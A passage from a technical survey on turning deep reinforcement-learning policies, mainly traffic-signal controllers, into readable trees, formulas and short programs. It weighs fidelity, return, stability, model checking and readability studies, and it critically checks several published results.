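A decision tree gives an action for every possible state, so its coverage is 100 per cent. A more useful measure is how much evidence supports each leaf. The drone trees had about 1,800 leaves each, so the 20,000 test records provide an average of only 11 per leaf. Farooq and Iqbal measured how often each leaf's action matched the network's in records left out of the fitting. The mean was 94 per cent, lower than the overall fidelity of 97.9 per cent. If this is a plain average over leaves, the rarely used leaves must be less reliable than the often used ones.

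A leaf that holds many records can also be worth examining. One leaf of a Ms. Pac-Man tree in *ReShap* holds 76,141 records, and the network chose action 7 in 75,899 of them. The leaf therefore matches the network's choice 99.7 per cent of the time, but the other 242 records may share some property that the tree doesn't test.

### Return when the rules are in control

The next step is to let the rules run the system. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found a striking mismatch between fidelity and return in two Atari games. They extended SILVER, an earlier method that uses SHAP scores to find the borders between a policy's actions. Their version works as follows:

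1. Convert each game image into 16 numbers, called features.
2. Calculate how much each feature contributed to the network's choice, and group states with similar contributions into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state about halfway between them.
4. Feed these border states to the network, record its actions, and fit a tree or a formula to the results.

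Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the readable models for that game were fitted to only 36 states. Road Runner has 18 actions, which form 153 pairs.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression matched its network's action in 82.9 per cent of states but played badly, while a decision tree for Road Runner matched its network's action in only 54.7 per cent of states but scored higher than the network. Some of Road Runner's 18 actions may have nearly the same effect, in which case many of the mismatches would not lower the score.

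Someone who wants to replace the network could consider the tree but should reject the regression. Neither explains the network well enough. The tree may play Road Runner well, but it differs from the network in almost half of all states. The regression matches the network's choice about five times in six, but its poor score means that its errors matter. They may fall on critical decisions, or they may lead the game into states that the network never reaches. A researcher could test this by measuring fidelity again in the states that the regression reaches, where a sharp fall would suggest the second cause.

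*ReShap*, the 2026 follow-up, drops the border states and fits the models to all recorded decisions. On Road Runner, the new tree for the deep Q-network earned 98.9 per cent of the network's return. Using all the records did not help every kind of model. The researchers also tried linear regression, which predicts the *number* of an action and rounds the result. In the lunar lander task, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If half the records in a region have action 1 and half have action 3, the average is 2, so the model fires the main engine although the network never did so there. For one network, the linear model's return was −258.1 per cent of the network's, because its errors built up until the lander crashed. A logistic regression for the same network earned 99.1 per cent.

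Ringer and Tokic extracted a lunar lander tree that scored 233 on average before any pruning, while the network it was extracted from averaged 149. The tree is useful to anyone who wants a better lander, but by Bewley's argument, its higher score suggests that it may not explain why the network scores only 149.

Policies with equal returns can behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that kept a pole balanced on a cart for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs. The network also earned the full score, but it adjusted the force smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between extremes. On a real machine, this could wear out the motor. At a junction, frequent switching would waste time on yellow lights. The paper treats the 50 runs as mathematical proof that the tree is stable, but 50 runs cannot rule out an occasional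 failure.

For traffic lights, the engineer should therefore record the longest wait and the number of phase changes as well as the return. A single left-turning driver who never gets a green light may barely affect the total delay. Testing the network and the rules on the same simulated arrivals also makes the comparison fairer, because neither is tested on lighter traffic.

### Stability when extraction is repeated

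Two rule sets that each agree with the network in 95 per cent of states can disagree with each other in up to 10 per cent. The engineer should therefore repeat the extraction with new records and different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and compare the resulting rule sets.

The comparison should start with the decisions, because different rules can describe the same policy, as the two trees for the toy junction did. Sufficient reasons are also worth comparing. They depend only on the decisions, so if two extractions give different sufficient reasons for the same state, they describe different policies.

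Farooq and Iqbal trained five trees on 50 features, each with a different random seed, and each tree used between 32 and 38 of the features. Distance to the nearest target accounted for the largest share of the tests, 18 per cent. A feature that appears in only one of five trees is weak evidence about the network, even if that tree has high fidelity.

Retraining the network is a separate test, because it can produce a different policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the random seed led to clearly different learning curves. Rules extracted from one network may therefore not apply to the next version, even if the city trains it with the same program and settings.

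The survey also warns against comparing returns from only a few training runs. In one set of Atari tests, more than half of the comparisons based on five runs per task found an improvement where none existed. One remedy is the interquartile mean, which averages the runs after dropping the best and worst quarters. It is useful for comparing training methods but dangerous for checking safety. Suppose seven simulated rush hours each have a return of −100 and an eighth ends in gridlock at −900. The ordinary mean is −200, but the interquartile mean is −100 because it leaves out the gridlock.

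### Trees that a machine can check

Simulation covers only the runs that someone tries, whereas a model checker calculates the probability of an event over all possible runs of a model. Farooq and Iqbal used the model checker PRISM on their drone trees. Five drones had to find three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and could send each other any of 128 messages. The researchers wrote 18 requirements, such as a collision probability of at most 1 per cent in a run of 200 steps.

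They turned each tree into a model in which a drone usually takes the tree's action and occasionally takes a random one, to allow for the tree's errors. A model of all five drones would have been very large, so they checked the drones in pairs and represented the other three by probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for the ten pairs.

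The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The researchers then ran the networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results.

| Event | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
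| The team captures all three targets in time | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The other failure concerned how well the drones divided up the work, where the trees reached 68.8 per cent and needed 75.

The calculation for the trees doesn't prove that the networks are safe. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound for carrying a result over from one to the other:

probability for the network ≤ probability for the tree + number of steps × share of disagreements

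The bound assumes the worst case, that any disagreement at any step could cause a collision. Here it is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203, or about 420 per cent, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. To bring the bound down to the required 1 per cent, the trees would need a fidelity of about 99.9965 per cent.

The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulations, which could have been run without the trees. The calculation is more useful if the trees replace the networks, but it still relies on estimates of how the other drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that their figures are not guaranteed upper limits.

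Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes. A computer can handle that many, but a person who spent ten seconds on each test would need five hours to read one tree, and few people would remember the first tests by the time they finished. Limiting the trees to ten layers of tests cut fidelity to 91.2 per cent. Allowing 20 layers raised it only to 98.3 per cent and more than doubled the number of nodes. For human inspection, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting just the paths that lead to likely collisions, which gives pieces of 8 to 15 nodes. Someone who reads only these pieces can check the known dangers but could miss a fault elsewhere in the tree.

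### Testing readability with people

The most direct way to test readability is to give people the rules and a task. In *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people do with an explanation, because ratings of confidence or understanding record only their opinions. Pierson's *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance* supports this view with a user study in which participants' trust did not directly correlate with their performance.

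*ReShap* includes a study with 50 participants, up from 30 in the 2025 SILVER paper. Participants saw one decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and answered four questions. Each question gave the values of three features, and they had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they present the results as charts and state no accuracy figure in the text.

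The questions also can't be answered from the tree in *ReShap*, because they give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, and that tree starts by testing feature 13. They do fit the tree in the SILVER paper, which tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,305, and then whether feature 2 is at most 6,695. In the second question, these features have the values 6,893, 765 and 6,188 respectively, all below the thresholds, which leads to action 7. The participants therefore probably used the older SILVER tree, which was fitted to 36 border states, so the study is poor evidence about the newer trees.

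Even perfect answers would show only that people can compare numbers with thresholds. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 features have no clear meaning, so participants could trace the path to action 7 without learning anything about the game. The study also did not compare the tree with another kind of explanation. The *ReShap* paper shows its trees cut to three layers of tests but reports the fidelity and return of the full trees, so readers see a simpler policy than the one evaluated.

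A planted fault would be a good test of the compiled formula, and it would be more informative here too. Half of the engineers could look for it with the extracted rules, and the other half with only recordings of the junction. If the first group found the fault more often, the rules would have helped with something engineers need to do.

### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often count the nodes of a tree instead. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out that the count can mislead, because a single decision uses only a few nodes. A balanced tree with 1,023 tests needs only ten for any one decision, but someone who wants to know the whole policy has to read them all.

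They therefore estimate the effort of working out one decision by the time a computer takes to choose an action, and the effort of reading the whole policy by the size of the program in bytes. Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy into plain Python, with every calculation written out and performed in order, because a fast library routine could otherwise make a complicated formula look simple.

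One of their examples, for Mountain Car, has three formulas, where x is the position and v the velocity:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. If v is −0.02 instead, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A person could do these sums by hand, but would need to try several states before noticing that the car pushes in the direction it is already moving.

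Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 policies to networks for classic control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were ordinary trees, trees with slanted tests, linear formulas and small neural networks. Without unfolding, policies of the same type received almost the same readability score whatever their size, which contradicts earlier user studies. After unfolding, trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by decision time, but small networks could beat trees of similar size when it was measured in bytes. No type of policy was best for every task. The best balance of readability and return came from a small network on the lunar lander and from a tree on Pong.

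The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 variables, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. This is discouraging for a junction with 80 detector bits, although many of those bits may be irrelevant to most decisions.

Kohler and colleagues also tested how long a program takes to prove that a small network never chooses certain actions in certain states. The proofs took exponentially longer as the networks became less readable by either measure. The researchers regard this as support for their measures, but it mainly shows that large networks are hard for computers to check. As the drone trees show, a policy can be easy for a computer to check and still be unreadable.

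No people took part in the study, and neither measure accounts for whether the reader understands the variables. If "north–south queue" were renamed "feature 12", the number of calculations and the structure of the program would stay the same, but an engineer could no longer tell what the rule is about. The two measures are therefore best for comparing policies that use the same state description, because their variables are equally familiar.

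## Trees, weighted formulas and programs for traffic signals

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Decision Tree from Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control*, give an example of a rule whose variables are numbered but not named. If bits 1, 20, 40, 41 and 49 are 1 and bits 2, 21, 42 and 50 are 0, straight east–west traffic gets green. Each bit records whether a car occupies one stretch of lane, but they don't explain which bit belongs to which stretch. Readers therefore can't check from the rule the paper's comment that there are more cars on the east–west lanes in this case.

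### Trees that copy a network

Zhu and colleagues' simulated junction resembles the one that Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues compiled into a formula. A deep Q-network chooses among four phases every 5 seconds, using bits that mark where cars are present in the last 150 metres before the lights. Its reward is negative and depends on the queue in each lane and how long the first car there has waited. Zhu and colleagues recorded 20 runs and fitted one tree with CART and another with ID3, a similar program that measures how mixed the records are using entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, instead of Gini impurity.

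The CART tree agreed with the network in 84.25 per cent of decisions on records left out of the fitting, and the ID3 tree agreed in 83.32 per cent. A rule that always chose the most common phase would agree in about 39 per cent. When the trees controlled the lights, CART earned 3.94 per cent more reward than the network and ID3 earned 4.93 per cent more. Zhu and colleagues call their method VIPER, but the published procedure only records the network's own runs and omits VIPER's repeated rounds and weights.

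They also drew a CART tree with only three layers of tests to make the policy easier to understand. Based on the record counts in its eight leaves, the tree matches the network in 66.7 per cent of the 13,852 records used for fitting. No leaf gives green to left turns from the east–west road, although the network chose that phase 1,180 times. If this tree controlled the lights, those drivers would never get a green light, as under the toy rules that left out EWL.

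The largest leaf holds 5,317 records in which three particular cells are empty, and the network chose action 1 in 82 per cent of them. If the actions follow the order in which the paper lists the phases, action 1 is the north–south left turn. The network may therefore default to a left-turn phase when the road is quiet, whereas many engineers would prefer to leave the main road on green. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but giving the network an empty junction as input would show which phase it chooses.

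Xiong, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different team from SPOT's, tried a harder case in *Co-Optimization and Interpretability of Intelligent–Traditional Signal Control Based on Spatiotemporal Pressure Perception*. Their learning controller runs the middle junction of five. The other four use max-pressure control, a hand-written rule that favours the phase with the highest pressure, which is the difference between the queues on its incoming lanes and those on the lanes they lead into. The neural network takes eight numbers for each of 24 lanes as input, including predictions of which cars will soon join a queue, and picks one of four phases every 5 seconds. In simulation, the average journey took 140 seconds, compared with 147 when the middle junction also used max-pressure and 406 with fixed timings.

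To explain the controller, they reduced the 192 numbers to 22, such as the total queue for each phase and the difference in pressure between the middle junction and each neighbour. They then fitted two models in turn. XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small trees, learned to imitate the network and gave a probability for each phase. A single tree with up to six layers of tests then learned from a mixture of these probabilities and the network's actual choices:

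target = 0.4 × XGBoost's probability + 0.6 × (1 for the phase chosen, 0 for the others)

Suppose the network chose EW, and XGBoost gave EW a probability of 55 per cent and NS 43 per cent. The targets are then 0.82 for EW and about 0.17 for NS, so the tree's training data reflects how close the decision was. Training on these targets raised the tree's accuracy from about 60 to 71.2 per cent. The tree still gets more than a quarter of decisions wrong, and Xiong and colleagues don't report running it as a controller, so it's unclear how much those errors matter.

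Two of its paths show how easy it is to over-interpret a tree. Both apply only when the junction is almost empty, with an average local queue below 0.04 cars. One path ends by comparing the pressure with the northern neighbour's. The probability of east–west green is 74 or 57 per cent depending on the result, so it is the most likely phase either way. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless present the comparison as a decision about helping the neighbour.

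The other path favours north–south green when the pressure difference with the western neighbour is −2.15 or less. They define this difference as local pressure minus the neighbour's, so a negative number means that the western junction has the higher pressure. Holding back east–west traffic then makes sense, because it avoids sending more cars there. They mistakenly take the negative number to mean that the western junction is much less loaded. The corrected explanation supports their claim of cooperation better than their own does.

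### A formula with consistent directions

The monotonic formula that Ault and colleagues trained controls the lights itself, giving green to the phase with the highest score. In mathematical terms, the derivative ∂g/∂sᵢ of the score g must exist for every variable sᵢ and must be either never negative or never positive. The formula has the form

score = [sum of (w × variable)^p over the phase's movements] × switching factor

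Each movement has six variables: the number of stopped cars, the number approaching, the total and average time the stopped cars have waited, the average queue per lane, and the average speed of approaching cars. Each variable has its own weight w and exponent p. The switching factor depends on how much yellow or all-red time the change would need. At the simulated junction, the controller chooses among 11 phases, and the formula has 352 adjustable numbers.

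They illustrate the idea with a simpler formula that only adds weighted variables. The table shows how much each variable contributes to the scores of two phases. In this example, westbound traffic has a green light while cars have built up in the eastbound left-turn lane.

| Movement | Queue | Approaching | Waiting time | Speed | Phase score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound straight | 0.00 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | |
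| Westbound left | 3.64 | 0.77 | 4.65 | 11.04 | 22.53 |
| Eastbound straight | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | |
| Eastbound left | 5.32 | 1.67 | 10.34 | 0.00 | 19.31 |

Westbound keeps its green mainly because cars are approaching quickly in its left-turn lane, which contributes 11.04. An engineer who knows that the eastbound left-turn lane is short and must not overflow could raise the weight on its queue by 61 per cent. This would increase the queue's contribution from 5.32 to about 8.57 and switch the lights in this situation. The new weight would apply in every other situation too, so the engineer would have to run the simulations again.

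Monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee that a formula gives busier roads more priority. A formula that gives a road less priority as its queue grows is also monotonic, so the engineer has to check the direction of each variable. The variables also depend on one another, so an extra car can lower a road's score even if the formula increases with each variable. If four cars have each waited 30 seconds, their average wait is 30 seconds, but it falls to 24 as soon as a fifth car stops behind them. With a large enough weight on average waiting time, the road's score would fall too.

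Ault and colleagues tested the controller on a simulation of a junction in Murray, Utah, using traffic the state recorded there on three days in 2019. Each simulated day had between 45,000 and 61,000 vehicles. The 19.4 per cent cut in delay came from training the formula to copy the Q-network's preferred action. Training it to copy the Q-values worked much worse, because a small formula can often rank the best phase first even if it can't reproduce the network's estimate for every phase.

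The trained formula beat actuated control after one simulated day in light and medium traffic. In heavy traffic it took 20 days to do so, and the Q-network still caused less delay. A slower evolutionary search found formulas that could compete with the network, and the best one cut delay by up to 30 per cent compared with actuated control. But on the medium-traffic day, the search needed about 600 simulated days to match actuated control, and nearly 4,000 more for its results to become stable. A formula of this form therefore loses little performance if it has the right weights, but those weights are hard to find while the lights are in use.

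### π-Light: searching for short programs

A formula with fixed terms can't easily express a rule such as "ignore the road ahead unless it is nearly full". *π-Light* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for small programs that can express such rules. The program gives a priority to each pair of an incoming lane and the outgoing lane it feeds. The controller adds up the priorities for each phase and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

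A program in this small language can add a quantity to v or subtract a quantity from it, with or without a multiplier, and it can use "if" and "else" to compare a quantity with a threshold. The available quantities are the number of cars on a lane, the number waiting, and the number within a chosen distance of the junction. Gu and colleagues allow at most six steps in a sequence and two levels of nested conditions.

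The search starts with an empty program and builds others by adding or changing one step at a time. Each new program controls the lights for one simulated run, and its reward is 1 divided by the average travel time. To decide which program to extend, the search uses

best reward found from this program + C × √(ln N / n)

where n is how often the search has visited this program and N how often it has visited the one it came from. Programs that have led to good results, or that the search has rarely visited, therefore get more attention. A separate procedure adjusts the thresholds and multipliers in 4 to 10 attempts. For the road network in Jinan, a search took 0.47 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 0.92 hours to train MPLight, one of the neural controllers in the comparison.

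The best program for one junction in Hangzhou has four lines:

```
v += cars waiting on the incoming lane
v += cars within 150 m on the incoming lane
if cars on the outgoing lane > 12:
    v -= cars on the outgoing lane
```

Suppose an incoming lane has eight cars within 150 metres, five of them waiting. The waiting cars count twice, so v is 13. If the outgoing lane has 12 cars, v stays at 13, but a thirteenth car reduces it to 0. An engineer can see this drop by reading the program and decide whether 12 is a sensible limit for a road of that length.

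In the program for Manhattan, v starts with the number of cars within 200 metres if an incoming lane has up to ten cars, and with the number waiting if it has more. Ten moving cars close to the junction therefore count as 10, but 11 moving cars count as 0 until one stops. Ault and colleagues' definition would rule this program out, since adding cars to a lane can lower its priority. The program still did well in simulation, with an average travel time of 204 seconds compared with 196 for the best neural controller.

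Gu and colleagues tested their programs on six road networks from five cities in the CityFlow simulator. The programs had the shortest travel times everywhere except Manhattan. The researchers then used the program from one Hangzhou junction unchanged in other cities. The table shows average travel times in seconds. The "best neural controller" also comes from the Hangzhou junction and is the best of those tested in that city.

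| City | Program trained there | Program from Hangzhou | Best neural controller from Hangzhou | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan | 275 | 278 | 404 | 340 |
| Atlanta | 231 | 240 | 328 | 261 |
| Manhattan | 204 | 209 | 893 | 316 |
| Los Angeles | 437 | 478 | 739 | 588 |

The program lost between 1 and 9 per cent when it moved to another city, while every transferred neural controller did worse than max-pressure. Gu and colleagues suggest that short programs transfer well because they have little room to overfit. The fixed framework, which they modelled on max-pressure, probably helps too. Whatever program the search finds, the controller adds up priorities over lanes, which makes sense at almost any junction. The comparison leaves out actuated control, so it doesn't show how much a typical American city would gain.

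### Shapley values

Many researchers keep the neural controller and explain its decisions with numbers. The SHAP scores mentioned earlier are estimates of *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for a decision among the facts about the state. To calculate the value for one fact, we reveal the facts one at a time, note how much that fact changes the expected output, and average the change over every possible order.

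At the toy junction, the policy chooses EWL when N = 0 and L = 1. With nothing known about the state, the chance of EWL is 2 in 8, or 25 per cent. Revealing N = 0 raises it to 50 per cent, and then revealing L = 1 raises it to 100 per cent. In the opposite order, L = 1 adds 25 points and N = 0 adds 50. Each fact has a Shapley value of 37.5 points, the average of 25 and 50, while E has a value of 0.

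These values correctly show that E is irrelevant, but they are a poor substitute for the rule. If the policy chose EWL whenever *either* fact was true, both values would be 12.5 points. A chart would again show two equal bars, even though the original rule requires both facts.

Shapley values also depend on the traffic. In the 100 records from the quiet north–south road, N is 0 in 80 per cent of decisions and L is 1 in 18 per cent. If we use these frequencies and treat the bits as independent, the value of L = 1 rises to about 74 points and that of N = 0 falls to about 12, although the policy and the state haven't changed. N = 0 gets little credit only because the north–south road is usually empty, but the policy would still choose NS if a single car arrived there. The sufficient reason, N = 0 and L = 1, doesn't change with the traffic.

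Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, used SHAP to estimate how each road detector affected a controller's choice among 11 phases at a roundabout with traffic lights. The controller was trained on real traffic data, and they found that the estimates made sense given the traffic volumes and the occupied lanes. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, applied SHAP to a deep Q-network that cut travel time by 21.49 per cent compared with fixed timings. According to Xiong and colleagues, this work showed that a higher count of left-turning vehicles significantly raised the Q-value of the matching phase. The opposite result would worry an engineer, so this is a useful basic check.

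SHAP can also help to compare two controllers. Xiong and colleagues trained one version of their controller with a reward that took the neighbours' pressure into account and another with a reward that did not. As they had hoped, the differences in pressure with the neighbours made up more of the total SHAP contribution in the first version (19.48 per cent) than in the second (14.39 per cent). However, they calculated the SHAP values on tree models that imitate the controllers, so errors in the imitation could account for some of the difference.

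### Attention weights

Some neural networks use attention to combine information from several sources, such as lanes, by giving each a weight. The network scores each lane and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In *AttendLight* (2020), the scores depend on how each lane compares with the average of all the lanes. The same network can control junctions with different numbers of lanes and phases.

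The weights are part of the calculation itself, so unlike Shapley values they need no extra estimation. But they only show how much of a lane's information enters the mixture, not how that information affects the score. Suppose the three lanes above push the score for NS by −1, +3 and 0 before weighting. The first lane has the largest weight but contributes −0.67, while the second contributes about +0.73 and makes the total positive. A chart of the weights alone would draw the engineer's attention to the wrong lane. In a real network, later layers transform the mixture again, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

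*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses attention between lanes and phases to produce a table of how strongly each phase is linked to the volumes and queues on each approach. It reports that the weights agree with established traffic engineering principles and that, in simulation, the controller has less delay than leading alternatives. This agreement is reassuring but, like the compiled formula's intuitive answers, can't rule out a rare fault.

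Their controller also has a mask that blocks any phase change that would break the signal timing and safety rules. An agency may find this more useful than the attention weights, because the mask works even when nobody understands the network's choice. A mask could also enforce a maximum wait, which would fix the toy policy's neglect of the east–west road without anyone having to explain it.

*A Structurally Interpretable Hybrid Multi-Head TD3 Framework* (2026) applies attention to behaviours instead of lanes. Its controller has several parts, each with its own style of control, and the attention weights determine how much each part influences the phase and the length of the green. These weights could be easier to discuss than weights on lanes, if each part behaves as its name suggests.

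### What an engineer can do with each

The table compares the methods by what a signal engineer can do with them. A tree appears twice because its uses depend on whether it replaces the network.

| Method | Predict the next phase | Look for faults | Adjust the controller | Run on cheap hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, network in charge | usually | yes, but confirm them on the network | no, retrain the network | no, the network still runs |
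| Tree in charge | always | yes | change a test or leaf | yes |
| Monotonic formula | always, with a calculator | check the weights and directions | change a weight | probably |
| Short program | always, by hand | read the program | change a line | yes |
| Shapley values | no | hints only | no | no |
| Attention weights | no | hints only | no | no |

"Usually" means about 84 per cent of decisions for Zhu and colleagues' larger trees and 71 per cent for Xiong and colleagues' tree. Shapley values and attention weights do badly in the table because they describe a decision after the network has made it. They can still help an engineer decide what to test. If a detector has a surprisingly large SHAP score, for instance, the engineer can change only that detector's reading and see whether the phase changes.

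A city choosing a new controller has good reason to prefer a short program, since it performed best in most of Gu and colleagues' tests and an engineer can read all of it. If a neural network already runs the lights, a tree provides more specific claims to test than a chart of weights.

Trees and programs greatly reduce the hardware needed. Zhu and colleagues count 190 numbers in a tree with five layers of tests, two for each of its 31 tests and four for each of its 32 leaves. They count 1,419 for their network, which appears to leave out the weights on its inputs, so the real gap is wider. Gu and colleagues calculate that their programs need only slightly more computation and memory than max-pressure. They argue that the programs could run on an 8-bit microcontroller with 2 kilobytes of memory, or on a 16-bit one with 512 bytes.

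### Use on real streets

None of these studies reports using its controller to run traffic lights on a public road. Gu and colleagues base their claim about microcontrollers on counts of operations and memory, and don't describe a test on a roadside device. Kwesiga and colleagues call their design deployable, but they too evaluated it in simulation. Learning controllers of any kind are still rare on the streets. Gu and colleagues cite a 2019 book for the figure that fewer than 5 per cent of traffic signals in the United States are "intelligent".

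A readable policy would remove one obstacle, but the controller also needs suitable detectors. Zhu and colleagues' trees use data on which stretches of road are occupied up to 150 metres from the lights. Ault and colleagues' formula needs speeds and waiting times, which they expect radar, cameras or connected vehicles to supply. The Hangzhou program has to count the cars on the roads leaving the junction, where a city may have no detectors. If an outgoing count stuck at zero, the program would keep sending cars into a full road, and reading its four lines would not reveal the fault.

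## What the state description keeps out of sight

A presence bit can also lose information about the road, as a stuck counter does. If one car passes through the first cell of the east road at 8:00 and twelve cars are queued there at 8:10, the bit is 1 both times, so a rule based on it has to give the same phase. "E = 1" means only that the cell isn't empty, though a reader may take it to mean that there is a queue.

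Extra cells help a little, because a queue fills several neighbouring cells and a rule could require three bits in a row to be 1. But three moving cars close together can produce the same bits, and the rule still can't include congestion, speed or the number of cars.

### Where the queue length disappears

Information about the length of the queue can be lost at the detector, in the network's input or in the vocabulary of the rules. The rules may look equally tidy in all three cases, but each case needs a different fix.

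| Where the loss occurs | What a reader of the rules finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports only presence | The rules can match every record, and nothing hints at a fault | Install better detectors and retrain the network |
| A camera counts the cars, but the network receives only presence bits | The same, until someone compares the decisions with the camera's data | Retrain the network with the counts |
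| The network receives counts, but the rules use presence bits | The same bits occur with different phases, which puts a ceiling on fidelity | Refit the rules with counts or thresholds |

The loss in the rules' vocabulary is the only one an engineer can repair without retraining the network, and only if they kept the original observations. It is also the only one that fidelity can reveal, because fidelity compares the rules with the network and can't detect a fact that neither of them receives.

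The engineer can test whether a missing input matters by picking two moments with the same bits but different queues, starting a simulator from each, and trying every phase. If the best phase differs, the network needs the missing input to choose the best phase both times.

Occasional sensor failures are less of a problem if they also occur during training. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for nine Atari games on lists of objects and their positions. When they hid 5 per cent of the objects and added random errors of a few pixels to the positions, the controllers still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

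The experiments also show that leaving information out of the state description can hurt rules more than networks. The controllers normally also received relations between objects, such as the distance between two of them. Removing these relations had a significant effect on the networks in only one game, but it harmed the decision trees extracted from such networks in six. Ordinary trees, unlike networks, can't compute relations that are missing from the state description.

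### How much of the road the controller sees

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues found that traffic controllers that received data on two or three cells of each movement earned lower rewards during training than the one that received only the nearest cell, even though they had more information. The researchers believe that these controllers had difficulty distinguishing a queued car from a passing one, and that a longer view, such as all ten cells, makes the difference clearer. They did not test this explanation.

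The missing speeds can't be the full explanation, because the controller that sees one cell faces the same ambiguity. A controller that sees three cells could also ignore two of them, so its best possible policy is at least as good. The extra bits must have made training harder, or the result was partly luck. The study describes one controller for each length of view, and another random seed might have changed the order. Training each controller several times would show whether the dip is real. If it is, and the conjecture about speeds is right, adding the cars' speeds to the input should remove it.

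A simpler addition to the state would be the current phase, which is already available from the lights but which the network doesn't receive. A car in the nearest cell is probably waiting if its light is red and moving if it is green. Without the phase, the input also doesn't show which choice would trigger 4 seconds of yellow, and no extracted rule can be "keep the current phase".

Zheng and colleagues include the phase, and they show that it can be enough together with the number of vehicles in each lane. Their argument assumes that cars arrive and leave at constant rates. For each lane,

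cars at the next step = cars now + arrivals − departures × g

where g is 1 if the lane has a green light and 0 if it has a red one. With eight cars, two arrivals and room for five departures, the next count is 5 on green and 10 on red. The action determines the next phase, so the counts and the phase contain all that the controller needs to predict what follows. It can learn the constant rates from experience.

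They tested several inputs in a simulation with uniform traffic. All of the controllers also received the phase.

| Input besides the phase | Average travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Vehicle counts | 31.66 |
| Vehicle counts and queue lengths | 37.93 |
| Image of the junction | 38.16 |
| Vehicle counts and image | 38.27 |
| Vehicle counts and waiting times | 39.35 |
| Queue lengths | 50.52 |
| Waiting times | 59.92 |

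Queue lengths and waiting times work poorly as the only inputs, probably because they leave out cars that are still approaching. Adding them to the car counts also made travel times longer, just as extra cells lowered the reward in the other study. In both cases, a controller could have ignored the additional input, so the problem seems to be learning to use it. The two studies are consistent about how much information a controller needs, because a count for the whole approach gives much more information about congestion than a few presence bits next to the lights.

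Zheng and colleagues trained a traffic-signal controller on one day of real traffic, stopped its learning and ran it on the next day. It did well until about 19:00, when traffic volume changed abruptly and a jam formed. A version that kept learning avoided the jam, but its policy changes with the traffic, so rules extracted from it in the afternoon might be wrong by the evening, even for the same vehicle counts and signal phases.

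### Different actions in states that look the same

*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) uses a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, to show how a missing input affects extracted rules. The agent starts in cell 0 and has to reach cell 3, but in cell 1 the controls are reversed, so "left" moves it right. When the agent observes its cell number, the extracted rules are clear: go left in cell 1 and right everywhere else. Following them takes three moves.

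In a second version, the agent sees only whether there is a wall on either side, so cells 1 and 2 look the same. Always going right there would send it back and forth between cells 0 and 1, and always going left would trap it between cells 1 and 2, so it has to choose at random. The extracted rule for these cells is to go left with a probability of 58 per cent and right with 42 per cent. This is close to the best that an agent without memory can do, though a reader might mistake it for indecision or poor training. With even odds, the agent needs nine moves on average.

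An agent with memory could solve the second version in three moves by going right, left and right. It would go left the first time it saw no walls and right the second time. Rules based only on the walls would match at most two of its three decisions. In a table of counts, its choices when it saw no walls would look random, and only the order of the records would show that they are fully predictable.

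The same thing can happen at a junction. If a controller alternates between NS and EW while both roads are busy, the records contain both phases for the same bits. Adding the previous phase to the state description would fix this example. Other controllers may depend on events from several minutes earlier, and the engineer may not know which events those are.

### Turning memory into a finite machine

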